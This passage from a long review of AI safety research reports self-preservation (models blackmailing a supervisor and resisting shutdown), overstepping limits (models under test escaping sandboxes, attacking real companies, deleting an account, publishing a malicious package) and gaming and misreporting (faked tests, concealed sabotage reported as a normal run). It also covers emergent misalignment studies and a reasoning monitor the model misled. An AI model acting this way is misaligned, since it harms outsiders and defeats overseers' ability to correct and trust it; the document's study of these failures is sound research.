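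These experiments differ from Anthropic's training in two ways that probably make their results worse. Anthropic's models learned from their own attempts at a task, whereas most of Dubiński and colleagues' models copied answers written by another model. When GPT-4.1 learned from its own wrong answers to trivia questions, misalignment under the original instruction was 11.6 per cent, compared with 21.6 per cent when it copied answers. Anthropic's models also reasoned in writing throughout. For DeepSeek-V3.1, training on answers with written reasoning reduced the rate from 18.4 to 3.1 per cent. The remedy may therefore be much more reliable in Anthropic's training, but nobody has yet searched for hidden triggers as thoroughly in full reinforcement learning.

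### Is the effect shallow?

Some of the doubts concern measurement. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, rescored the same answers with different judges and slightly different cut-offs, and the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 per cent. They also trained a small model on odd but harmless data. Training on unpopular tastes in art and music produced a rate of 5.88 per cent, and training on scatological answers produced 4.52 per cent. A low rate might therefore mean only that unusual training has worn away the model's earlier good behaviour.

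Three of the same researchers then helped build a better test, described in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026). It replaces the usual handful of questions with 3,202 items covering eight kinds of misbehaviour, with items too close to the training subject removed. The team trained eight open models on thirteen harmful datasets and, for twelve of the datasets, also trained versions on good answers to the same prompts. Those versions showed almost no misalignment, so neither the test questions nor fine-tuning in itself can explain the misalignment in the models trained on harmful data. This settles a good part of the measurement dispute, although each model had only one training run per dataset. The team also found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could misbehave in different ways, which is a reason to distrust any single figure, including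 the famous 20 per cent.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, accept that narrow training can cause broad misalignment but think people have made it sound mysterious. They used the model's activations before any harmful training to measure how close each test question was to the training data. After training, closer questions got worse answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. Rewriting the same content as code instead of advice, or the reverse, cut misalignment by about half. They also dispute that there is one general evil persona. Models told to be evil didn't show the same consistent pattern with distance. When they took a "misalignment direction" from an insecure-code model and removed it from a model trained on bad medical advice, misalignment rose from 4.5 to 15.3 per cent.

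This is a strong case against the idea that fine-tuning makes a whole model malicious, and it fits the fishing-trip result well. It is a weaker case for being relaxed, because a predictable side effect can still do harm, and predicting this one requires knowing which data was bad. It also doesn't rule out a role for personas. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified a persona in a model's activations before any harmful training and then intervened on it, using random directions as a control. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) moved such a direction into a related model, where it had a small effect, making 2.83 per cent of answers misaligned. They report that whether training uses the direction at all depends on the training method. Personas therefore seem to be one route to emergent misalignment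 in some models.

The other common doubt is that a flaw so easy to remove can't be serious. Wang and colleagues reduced GPT-4o's misalignment to 0.1 per cent with 120 examples of secure code. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) at first saw their model recover after 40 examples of good financial advice, and they couldn't make it misaligned again. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and they could make the model misaligned again. They conclude that the whole phenomenon is brittle, which seems right for their one model and dataset. But their correction also weakens the argument that a little good data fixes the problem. Anthropic still has the best evidence against that argument, because its models kept much of their misbehaviour on agentic tasks after realistic safety training.

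### Quality control or evidence about character

For mainstream LLM safety, this is mostly a problem of quality control. Companies often fine-tune models, and a customer or an attacker could spoil one with data that looks harmless. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* tests safeguards for companies that sell fine-tuning as a service, and examines whether customers can still teach the model what they want. Wang and colleagues advise developers to check their data most carefully near the end of training. Filtering can still miss harmful data, since few people would think to remove a list of numbers. But ordinary human mistakes may be less dangerous than the experiments suggest. When Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on real people's wrong answers, it became noticeably misaligned only when it had also become partly incoherent.

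Existential-safety researchers are more interested in behaviour the model picked up without being trained on it. Developers can't show a model every situation it will meet, so they rely on good behaviour generalising from the cases they train on. Emergent misalignment shows that a few thousand training examples can lead to bad behaviour in situations very different from those examples. Anthropic's limited success in shaping Claude's character suggests that good behaviour may generalise less easily.

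Reward hacking is a more serious case than the insecure-code result, whose severity is easy to exaggerate. Betley and colleagues call the insecure-code behaviour diffuse and say it isn't directed at a goal. A chatbot that recommends hitmen isn't carrying out a plan, and its developer would soon find out. By contrast, Wang and colleagues point out that as models take on work people can't check, developers will reward cheating without knowing it. If learning to cheat also leads models to deceive people and remove safety checks, the flaw will enter through the tasks where people are least able to notice it. The insecure-code effect was also stronger in the more capable models that Betley and colleagues tested, which is some reason to expect it in future models, though how far such experiments apply to them is disputed.

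Companies have commercial reasons to fix a coding model that fakes its tests, but less reason to keep looking for misbehaviour once the model passes ordinary evaluations. Outsiders can't easily continue the search, because the cues that trigger hidden misbehaviour come from the training data, which usually only the developer has seen.

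## Staged tests of misbehaviour and the real intrusions of 2026

Researchers who worry about AI systems powerful enough to end civilisation can't experiment on such systems, so they experiment on current models. One approach is to put a model in a made-up situation where a dangerous system would misbehave, and see what it does. The results pass the transfer test only if they carry over from made-up situations to real ones and from current models to stronger ones. In 2026 several companies found that models they were testing had broken into other companies' systems, so researchers could finally compare staged misbehaviour with real misbehaviour.

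### Blackmail in a fictional office

In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, the best-known of these experiments. It covered 16 leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other developers, according to the technology news site VentureBeat. Each model worked in a simulated company, where it could read emails and act without approval. In the most famous scenario, the emails show that a supervisor is having an affair and plans to shut the model down at five o'clock. The model can threaten to expose him unless he cancels the shutdown. The highest blackmail rate for any model was 96 per cent. In other scenarios models leaked defence blueprints or, in an extreme case, took actions that could have led to someone's death.

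The models' written reasoning often resembled the classic argument for why a machine might resist being switched off. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) quotes a model instructed to serve American interests. It called blackmail "an ethical gray area" but favoured it on the grounds that a shut-down model can't serve anyone's interests.

When the researchers removed the threats to the models and their goals, the models behaved harmlessly, with one exception. Blackmail rates also depended on the details of the scenario. According to a news report, *Anthropic says most AI models, not just Claude, will resort to blackmail*, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini blackmailed in only 9 and 1 per cent of runs in an adapted version. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached 12 per cent, but only in a scenario customised for it. Fortune (2025) quotes the researchers' view that similar results across developers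 point to a general risk rather than one company's mistake. It also notes that the researchers had deliberately limited the models' choices.

A high rate in such a test doesn't mean that the behaviour is common. Roughly:

rate in ordinary use = P(situation arises) × P(model misbehaves | situation)

The study estimated how often models misbehave once they are in one of a few invented situations. Nobody knows how often such situations come up in real use. If one office task in a million resembled the blackmail scenario, a model that blackmails 96 per cent of the time would do so about once in a million tasks, and one that does so 9 per cent of the time about once in 11 million. A company that sells an email assistant could reasonably give priority to more common faults. People who fear loss of control also care about rare events, because a single one may be enough to lose control of a powerful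 model.

### Doubts about staged tests

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute, 2025) compares this kind of work to an earlier scientific embarrassment, the ape-language research of the 1970s. Many scientists at the time thought apes were about to master human language. A chimpanzee called Washoe had signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and the psychologist Herb Terrace hoped for similar things from his own chimpanzee, Nim. But when Terrace went through the recordings of Nim's sessions, he found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it, and Nim's sixteen-sign "sentence" was mostly repeated demands for an orange.

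Summerfield and colleagues see similar faults in research on *scheming*, which means covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals. They think it relies too much on anecdotes. In one widely repeated story, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and pretended to be blind, but a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and had done the browsing for it. They also want more control conditions and less talk of what models believe and intend, since an actor can play a gangster convincingly without being one. In their view, the blackmail study shows that models can produce such behaviour but gives little evidence of how often they would in a less contrived situation. They say they want better evidence because the danger deserves to be taken seriously.

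One of the researchers involved in the blackmail study accepted much of this but thought the need for controls depends on the purpose of the experiment. Controls are essential for estimating how likely a model is to misbehave. If the aim is to refute the claim that a developer's safety training always works, one counterexample is enough, however artificial. The blackmail study had this second aim and stated it prominently. That is a fair defence of the study, though a figure like 96 per cent looks like an estimate of likelihood, and many readers will have taken it for one. The same researcher drew a different conclusion from the comparison with actors. Users of a chatbot nearly always deal with the same character, the assistant, so it makes sense to ask what that character seems to want.

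Other critics object that a model in these experiments is only reasoning through a scenario it was given. If its instructions conflict, it has to pick one, and any choice can be made to look like a plot. They distinguish a misaligned AI, which has goals of its own, from a failure to align, which is an engineering fault. They joke that a model writing about self-preservation is about as good a sign of dangerous future AI as a model writing about universal oneness is of spiritual future AI. They see current models as messy rather than powerful, and say that such models can't keep a goal when the wording changes slightly, let alone carry out a long deception.

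This is a good reason not to read desires into text. That reason matters less when the model can act, because a blackmail email harms its victim just as much if messy engineering caused it. But the cause matters a great deal for the transfer test, because confusion should become rarer as models improve, while a stable tendency to put the task before everything else could become more dangerous.

### Does the model know it's a test?

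Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, as the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed. A test can then understate misbehaviour if the model behaves well because it suspects someone is watching, or overstate it if the model plays a villain because it suspects the scenario isn't real.

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, which followed up the blackmail study with newer models. In one scenario, the model is a research agent at an AI company, and the project leader has overruled its objection to an experiment that would remove another model's ability to report on itself. The researchers ran the scenario 20 times with each of 12 models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of those. In one transcript, it secretly disabled the procedure, reported a normal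 run, and disclosed this only when the project leader asked pointed questions.

The other 11 models had a single case of hidden interference in 220 runs, though many of them interfered openly. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, blocked or changed the work without permission in 13 of its 20 runs, but told the team.

Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in a test in 12 of its 20 runs, more often than any other model. It secretly interfered in seven of those 12 runs (58 per cent) and in four of the other eight (50 per cent), but with so few runs that difference means very little. Lynch and colleagues still find it striking that the model with the most hidden sabotage also mentioned a possible test most often. They warn against ranking models by these rates, because they searched for scenarios that would produce failures and tuned this one on only some of the models. A model that never secretly interfered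 in 20 runs could still have a true rate of about 16 per cent.

Their results on fraud give some support to the view that current models are messy, since it's hard to see a consistent aim in how OpenAI's GPT-5.5 behaved. The user is a company founder who wants to hide from his investors a payment to himself. In one run the model sent the investors a misleading figure and removed the payment from a spreadsheet, then refused to falsify the board minutes. In another run it sent the same figure, found stronger evidence of fraud, and warned the investors without telling the founder.

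### Fixing the score and fixing the behaviour

Responding to a bad test result by training the model on similar cases can be a bad idea, as Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic found when they tried it.

They first considered whether training had accidentally rewarded behaviour like the blackmail, or whether the behaviour had spread from training on other tasks. They concluded that the main problem was a gap in Claude 4's safety training, nearly all of which had consisted of conversations where the model didn't use tools or act by itself. In an unfamiliar situation, it apparently fell back on what pretraining had taught it about AIs, much of it from science fiction. One piece of evidence is that the model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

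The researchers then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several sets of examples and measured how often, in fictional dilemmas, it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed a person for a crime. The figures are averages over the three kinds of misbehaviour.

| Training examples | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| The AI faces a similar dilemma and behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
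| The same, but the AI also explains its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| A user faces a dilemma and the AI gives advice | 3 million | about 1% |

Ten thousand examples of good behaviour in nearly identical dilemmas made surprisingly little difference. Examples that also gave reasons worked much better. The advice examples worked as well as a set 28 times larger, although in them the AI only talks about somebody else's dilemma.

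Training on dilemmas like those in the test lowered the test score but didn't improve the model's results on separate automated audits. Training this way therefore makes the test less useful for detecting the problem while leaving most of the problem in place. The model trained on advice did better on the audits too. Anthropic had already used test-like dilemmas to train Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never blackmailed anyone. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved considerably more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with the newer methods.

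Training on documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude and on stories about admirable AIs also cut the blackmail rate in another experiment from 65 to 19 per cent. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) likewise reduced misbehaviour by training models on documents about the models' guidelines before the usual alignment training.

These results concern transfer from one situation to another. They are weaker evidence about transfer to stronger models, since most of the experiments used Anthropic's small and medium-sized models. Kutasov and colleagues warn that the methods might become less effective as models improve, and wouldn't stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. They add that Opus 4.5's perfect score on the fictional dilemmas doesn't guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. Anthropic has used these methods on every model it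 has released since Opus 4.5, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos 5, which later attacked real companies.

### How models under test reached real companies

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar cases and found three that month, which it describes in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). A fourth turned up in August, and a search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

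All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. The models had internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing company, although their instructions said they didn't. The instructions also didn't say which systems were off limits, and the models ran without the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks.

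| Model | What it did | How it described the target |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, attacked a company whose name nearly matched the fictional target's, and in at least one of them copied user data and deleted an account | Real, but part of the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Simulated |
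| An unreleased research model | Attacked an outside company after its assigned target shut down | Simulated, until it recognised a real company and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered an outsider's system after failing to abandon the task | Part of the exercise |

Other developers had similar cases. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026), Meta said in August that one of its models had exploited a weakness in an outside service "in a manner similar to previously reported instances". CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* counted it as the third such disclosure in a few weeks. In September Google confirmed a case of its own, The Indian Express reported.

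### Configuration failure or recklessness

In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The argument is that the models had been instructed to attack something and told that nothing they could reach was real. Realistic details are normal in these exercises, so they are weak evidence that a target is real. If someone had checked the connection, no outsider would have been harmed. Meta's case can be read the same way, since *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service* (Moon, 2026) reports that the company blamed a mistake by its testing partner.

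Anthropic changed its mind in a much longer assessment in September. It still thinks a properly sealed environment would have prevented the incidents, but it now also finds two kinds of misalignment. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other is recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a task. Anthropic regrets relying so heavily in July on what the models said about their own beliefs.

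Mythos 5 is the most worrying case. Early in the run it wrote that publishing its package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then convinced itself that the internet was fake. It looked for money to pay for a phone number it needed, a step few human contestants would have thought was part of the game. To test whether the evidence was unclear, Anthropic showed each item separately to fresh copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79 per cent of the items to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly labelled the incoming evidence as real in only about 1 per cent of its actions.

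The investigators also replayed parts of the run with small changes. When they added stronger evidence that the internet was real, just before the model committed to publishing the package, the share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent. It still went ahead in roughly 45 per cent of replays, about as often as before. When they added one line stating outright that the system was live and on the public internet, the model gave up on publishing the package every time, though in 22 per cent of replays it then looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped it 90 per cent of the time if it came immediately before the model's next action, but only 40 per cent of the time if it came three turns earlier.

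These replays are the best evidence for recklessness because they don't depend on the model's self-reports. But each replay starts from a transcript in which the model is already misbehaving, and other language models did much of the scoring. Anthropic also used natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into descriptions. In 19 per cent of the actions where Mythos 5 described its environment as simulated, the autoencoders' descriptions suggested the environment was real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the autoencoders can produce false descriptions.

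By contrast, when investigators interrupted Opus 4.7 with questions, it said in 89 per cent of answers that the company was real and in 75 per cent that it had permission to be there. Further proof that the company was real did not change its behaviour. A notice that access was forbidden cut the share of replays in which it touched the company's site from about 69 to 23 per cent, and a direct note from the operator cut that share to zero. Clearer instructions would probably have prevented this incident, even with the internet connected.

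The research model looked at first like good news. It was the most recent of the three models in the July report, and it stopped by itself when it recognised a real company, so Anthropic suggested cautiously that more advanced models might respond better. But in replays from that point it backed off within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. If each stretch of ten actions were an independent chance to stop, it would have stopped within a hundred actions about 43 per cent of the time:

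1 − (1 − 0.055)^10 ≈ 0.43

If the chances weren't independent, it might have gone on indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

Another incident is hard to blame on configuration. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it internet access. Anthropic's September assessment doesn't cover that case. METR is independently investigating the other four. This is needed because nearly all the published evidence about them comes from the company that built the models.

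### What the intrusions add to the staged tests

The intrusions resolve some of the doubts about staged tests. Anthropic's incidents happened in routine tests of hacking skill that were not designed to provoke misbehaviour, and they harmed outsiders. The tests were still far from ordinary use, because the models had been told to attack something and ran without their usual safeguards. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely when nobody has asked Claude for a cyberattack. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so current models are no longer too inconsistent to pursue one aim for long.

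But the real failures looked rather different from the staged ones. The models wouldn't, or couldn't, leave a task unfinished, whereas people who had read about the blackmail study would have been looking for self-preservation. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence, no cooperation between models and no goal beyond the assigned task. Nobody was threatening to replace the models, and they weren't trying to survive. The early Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times, but a fault in the setup kept it going. When investigators replayed the research model's run with a command for ending the task without penalty, it always used the command within four turns of losing its target.

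Anthropic missed the problem before release because none of its tests combined mixed evidence about whether the environment was real with a task that had no permitted solution. It has since built such tests. In 150 simulated runs for each model, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent, compared with 31 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were fake. This makes their rates difficult to interpret, since a model that behaves badly only in simulations is harmless if it can always recognise them. Mythos 5 could not always do so.

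The incidents also exposed a weakness in monitoring. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning to catch sabotage and reckless behaviour. It flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's claims about a simulation misled the monitor too. It flagged about half when the reasoning was removed. Anthropic's newer monitors, which watch for a model leaving its test environment, reliably caught the behaviour.

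A mainstream safety team can respond to most of this by sealing the environment, stating the limits, letting the model quit, and monitoring it while it works. Existential-safety researchers can accept all of these repairs and still be uneasy about why they were needed. The models did harm without malice because they treated overcoming obstacles as part of the job, which is the kind of behaviour described in the old arguments about goal-directed machines. The damage was recoverable because the models were only moderately capable and soon ran out of time or access.

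### Will stronger models be different in kind?

Some people think that none of this evidence, whether reassuring or worrying, is very informative about superhuman systems. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a break between systems that people can still correct and systems that could overpower humanity. In their view, engineers can learn from mistakes before the break, but the real test of a method comes only after it, when a mistake may leave no chance to try again.

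Thane Ruthenis gave a different argument for a break in a 2023 post, *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. Ruthenis writes that the fear of such systems comes from thinking about humans, who make plans, deceive one another and fight over small differences in values. A machine that did these things much better than people would be extremely dangerous. Optimists had studied language models and found no hidden scheming in them. Ruthenis accepts that finding but concludes only that language models aren't the kind of system people fear. On this view, the limits that keep language models safe also keep them from doing original science, so a company that removes the limits removes the safety too. It might do so with a small design change, while everyone still thinks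 of the system as just another language model.

Later developments have weakened part of this argument. Ruthenis thought language models were safe from such accidents and could be made a thousand times larger without acquiring aims of their own. Since then, developers have used reinforcement learning to make models reason at length and work alone for hours. That may have been the small change to the design, in which case today's models belong to the dangerous class and experiments on them are very relevant. If it wasn't, then systems of the supposedly safe kind have become far more capable than the argument implied they could. The warning about outdated reassurance holds up better, and Anthropic's July account of its own incidents is a mild example of such reassurance.

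A reviewer of the post took a position in between. The reviewer argued that success in aligning current models doesn't show that the problem is easy, because the theories that predict catastrophe also predict roughly the behaviour we see now. On this view, catastrophe becomes likely when a system has a complicated goal, has to act in situations that nobody can simulate properly, and is capable enough for its mistakes to be disastrous. No current system meets all three conditions. But the reviewer thought current models still provide some evidence, since they probably share some important abilities with the human brain, and that people should use a theory to learn from them rather than extend trends.

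Those who expect gradual change think developers can find failures in each generation of models and correct them before the next. Christiano relied partly on this hope when he defended his work on human feedback. Kutasov and colleagues describe the same routine: find a failure, guess its cause, test the guess, and check the remedy on cases the model hasn't trained on. Anthropic calls the intrusions "valuable warning shots" and believes current methods can probably deal with these failures. It doesn't claim that these methods will be enough for extremely powerful models, and it supports slowing the development of the most advanced AI so that safety research can keep up.

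The record so far suggests that developers can reduce misbehaviour through iteration but can't reliably forecast it. In the simulated capture-the-flag test, Anthropic's models from Opus 4.6 to Mythos 5.1, in the order the company lists them, took severely harmful actions in 21, 27, 22, 39, 82, 12, 31 and 33 per cent of runs. Anthropic reduced the behaviour after Mythos 5, but nobody could have predicted Mythos 5's behaviour from the models before it. Changes in training seem to matter more here than any smooth trend in capability. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to improve the next model, but less so for anyone who has to judge from the current model whether the next one will be safe to test.

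### Two philosophical objections

The philosopher David Thorstad questions whether the arguments for catastrophe were strong enough to begin with. In Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, he separates three claims that people often run together:

- Power would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of agents would in fact pursue power.
- They would pursue it so far that humanity permanently lost control of its future.

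The argument for catastrophe needs the last claim, and Thorstad thinks its defenders mostly establish the first. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An AI system might have several goals too. The usual examples of machines pursuing one goal absurdly far come from very simple systems. Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It answered no and gave sensible moral reasons.

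The distinction between the three claims is useful, but the experiment with GPT-4o carries little weight after the intrusions. Investigators asked Anthropic's research model whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real. It answered no in 225 of 300 responses, but in 210 of those 225 it carried on with the task anyway, usually by arguing that the target was simulated or by narrowing what it planned to do. A model can therefore give the right answer and still argue that the question doesn't apply. However, Mythos 5 did abandon its plan when the evidence left no room for argument, so something other than the task influenced its behaviour. That is closer to Thorstad's picture of competing goals than to a machine with a single goal.

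His other paper, *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026), deals with the reply that people could switch off a dangerous system. He accepts that some current models resist shutdown in some situations, and that some future ones probably will too. He doesn't think it follows that they would resist when their actions were about to cause an existential catastrophe. An agent that cared at all about human welfare would have an unusually strong reason to stop in that case.

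Thorstad looks closely at a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that continuing would lead to their being shut down. The three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. Telling the models to allow shutdown cut the rate to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Even after the strongest instruction, Grok 4 resisted 2 per cent of the time. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply, or why the shutdown was happening. Thorstad concludes that people should make shutdown requests clear, and the results are far from showing that this is impossible.

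The intrusions mostly support him on this point, since the models that had a way to stop were often willing to use it. They also show that much depends on the request being clear. Mythos 5 obeyed a plain reminder of its limits but usually returned to the task within three turns. A person who doesn't know that anything is wrong can't send the reminder, and two of the companies that Claude attacked didn't notice until Anthropic told them.

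Thorstad also argues that the technical solutions to the shutdown problem carry a high *safety tax*, meaning that they make a system worse at its work. Anthropic had to weigh this kind of trade-off when it trained Mythos 5. One version's training included exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible, and weak evidence suggested that they made it lazy. Another version was trained without the exercises and was also penalised for asking the user unnecessary questions. It was more pleasant to work with, and Anthropic's staff preferred it. The company released this second version, although it scored slightly worse on alignment tests. Later experiments suggested that the exercises hadn't caused much laziness, and Anthropic now calls leaving them out a mistake.

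## Discrimination, dependence and harms that build up

Many existential-safety researchers pay less attention to discrimination, emotional dependence on chatbots and job losses to AI than to incidents like the 2026 intrusions. They rarely deny that these harms are serious, but they leave them to others because they don't expect extinction or anything comparable to result. Some critics reply that such harms could lead to an existential catastrophe, and others object to the usual idea of a catastrophe.

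### Why many researchers leave these harms to others

Kasirzadeh (2024) writes in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that people usually separate existential risks from social ones by how much of the world they affect and whether society can recover. If one firm's hiring program marks down women, the women it rejects lose income and perhaps a career. But a court can order the firm to stop and pay compensation, and the rest of the economy carries on. Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, said in a 2023 interview that Silva and Oduro quote that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter".

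AI ethics is also less neglected than safety. It has its own conferences and, in Silva and Oduro's count, nearly twice as many papers, so a researcher who fears extinction can reasonably expect others to work on hiring bias. Critch didn't fully accept this reasoning, since he scored fairness and accountability well above robustness for how much they help existential safety.

The point about scale is weaker for AI than for a prejudiced manager, because thousands of employers can use the same model. Suppose each of ten firms has a 50 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting a qualified applicant. If ten managers decide independently, the chance that all ten reject her is about one in a thousand. If all ten firms use one model that always gives her the same score, that chance is 50 per cent.

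Recoverability is harder to judge for emotional dependence. Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026), in *Affective AI Safety*, argue that this harm develops over weeks or months of conversation, so tests that examine one reply at a time miss it. They cite an analysis of chats with users who had bad experiences, in which the chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70 per cent of messages. That figure can't show how common the problem is, because it comes only from those users. They also cite evidence that people who talk to flattering chatbots become surer they were right in a quarrel and less willing to make up.

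Their most worrying claim is that a chatbot can gradually change what a person cares about, which makes the person less able to notice the change. People can only repair harm they notice. But the claim is argued from the psychology of emotion and has not been measured. It would also be hard to test because, if they are right, the people affected can't reliably report the change.

### How smaller harms could add up

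Kasirzadeh, who also co-wrote two of the surveys of safety research, distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe. A *decisive* risk is one of a sudden, overwhelming event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent machine. An *accumulative* risk comes from a series of smaller disruptions that wear down society's ability to recover, until some further shock causes a collapse it can't reverse. She illustrates this with an imaginary world in 2040:

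1. Convincing fakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible.
2. Criminals have hijacked huge numbers of household devices and use them to attack power and communication networks.
3. Surveillance and discriminatory profiling have become routine. People censor themselves and no longer trust their governments.
4. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent own over 70 per cent of the world's wealth.
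5. A cyberattack cuts the power across three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and distrust gets in the way of restoring order.
6. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

The early steps exaggerate harms that already happen, but the later ones are much less well supported. A simultaneous attack on three continents' power grids would be a disaster even for a healthy society, so it's hard to tell how much the earlier harms contribute to the outcome.

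The last step is the weakest. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected. Her example is COVID-19, which spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The example is awkward because interconnection also helped those economies recover. They mostly did so within a few years, partly thanks to vaccines that depended on international supply chains.

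A simple model shows what the argument needs. Suppose AI does d units of damage to a society's institutions every year, and people repair a fraction r of the total damage. The damage then levels off at:

total damage = d / r

If d, the damage added each year, is 4 and people repair a fifth of the accumulated damage annually, the total settles at 20. If they repair only a twentieth, it settles at 80. Since steady harm levels off in this model, an accumulative catastrophe requires either rising harm or harm that weakens repair. Distrust could plausibly weaken repair, for example by leading people to ignore emergency instructions.

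Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes the related criticism that the feedback in Kasirzadeh's scenario nearly always makes things worse, whereas real societies notice trouble and react. This is slightly unfair, since Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries, but she doesn't explain why they should keep falling short.

Another objection is that nobody can track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh answers that this complexity is a reason to build better monitoring, with separate bodies that watch their own sectors and share data. The proposal is sensible and would cost little compared with the harm it might prevent. It doesn't show that the risk is large, though. She compares accumulative risk to climate change, but nobody can measure how close a society is to collapse as well as climate scientists can measure carbon dioxide.

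### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, including David Krueger, 2025) describes a catastrophe that could happen without an AI rebellion or a sudden shock.

Their argument begins with why institutions serve people. People vote and choose what to buy, but institutions also depend on them for labour. In the United States, wages make up about 60 per cent of the economy's output and consumer spending about 70 per cent. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate.

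AI then becomes a better or cheaper substitute for people in one role after another. A company that insists on human decisions loses business to one that doesn't, and states face similar pressure from their rivals. As wages shrink, people have less to spend, so companies have less reason to make what people want. A government that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that live on oil revenue. An automated police force wouldn't refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Meanwhile, AI systems produce more of what people read and watch, and many people turn to them for friendship.

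These changes also reinforce one another. Companies that profit from automation can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, which makes further automation easier. Obvious remedies can also backfire. If the state supports everyone who has lost a job, people keep their income, but the state gains power over them and needs them less.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people may be richer than today but have little say in what happens. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Only absolute disempowerment threatens survival directly, but relative disempowerment could still count as an existential catastrophe if it permanently deprived humanity of its potential.

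This scenario poses a problem for both research agendas because every AI system in it might do exactly what its owner asks. Better alignment in that sense could even speed up the process by making AI a more attractive substitute for people. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

Dependence on chatbots could be an early part of it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines real conversations with AI assistants, suggests that people will first have to compete with other people who use AI, and only later with AI working alone. If AI-assisted workers win because they are faster, even though their work reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from those values while people still nominally do it.

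The weakest step in the argument is the inference that people who aren't needed will have no power. Pensioners mostly don't work, yet politicians court them because they vote. Norway has large oil revenues and remains a democracy. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that institutions developed when states depended on workers protect pensioners and Norwegians, and that those institutions might not last. That may be true, but it is a prediction about a situation without precedent.

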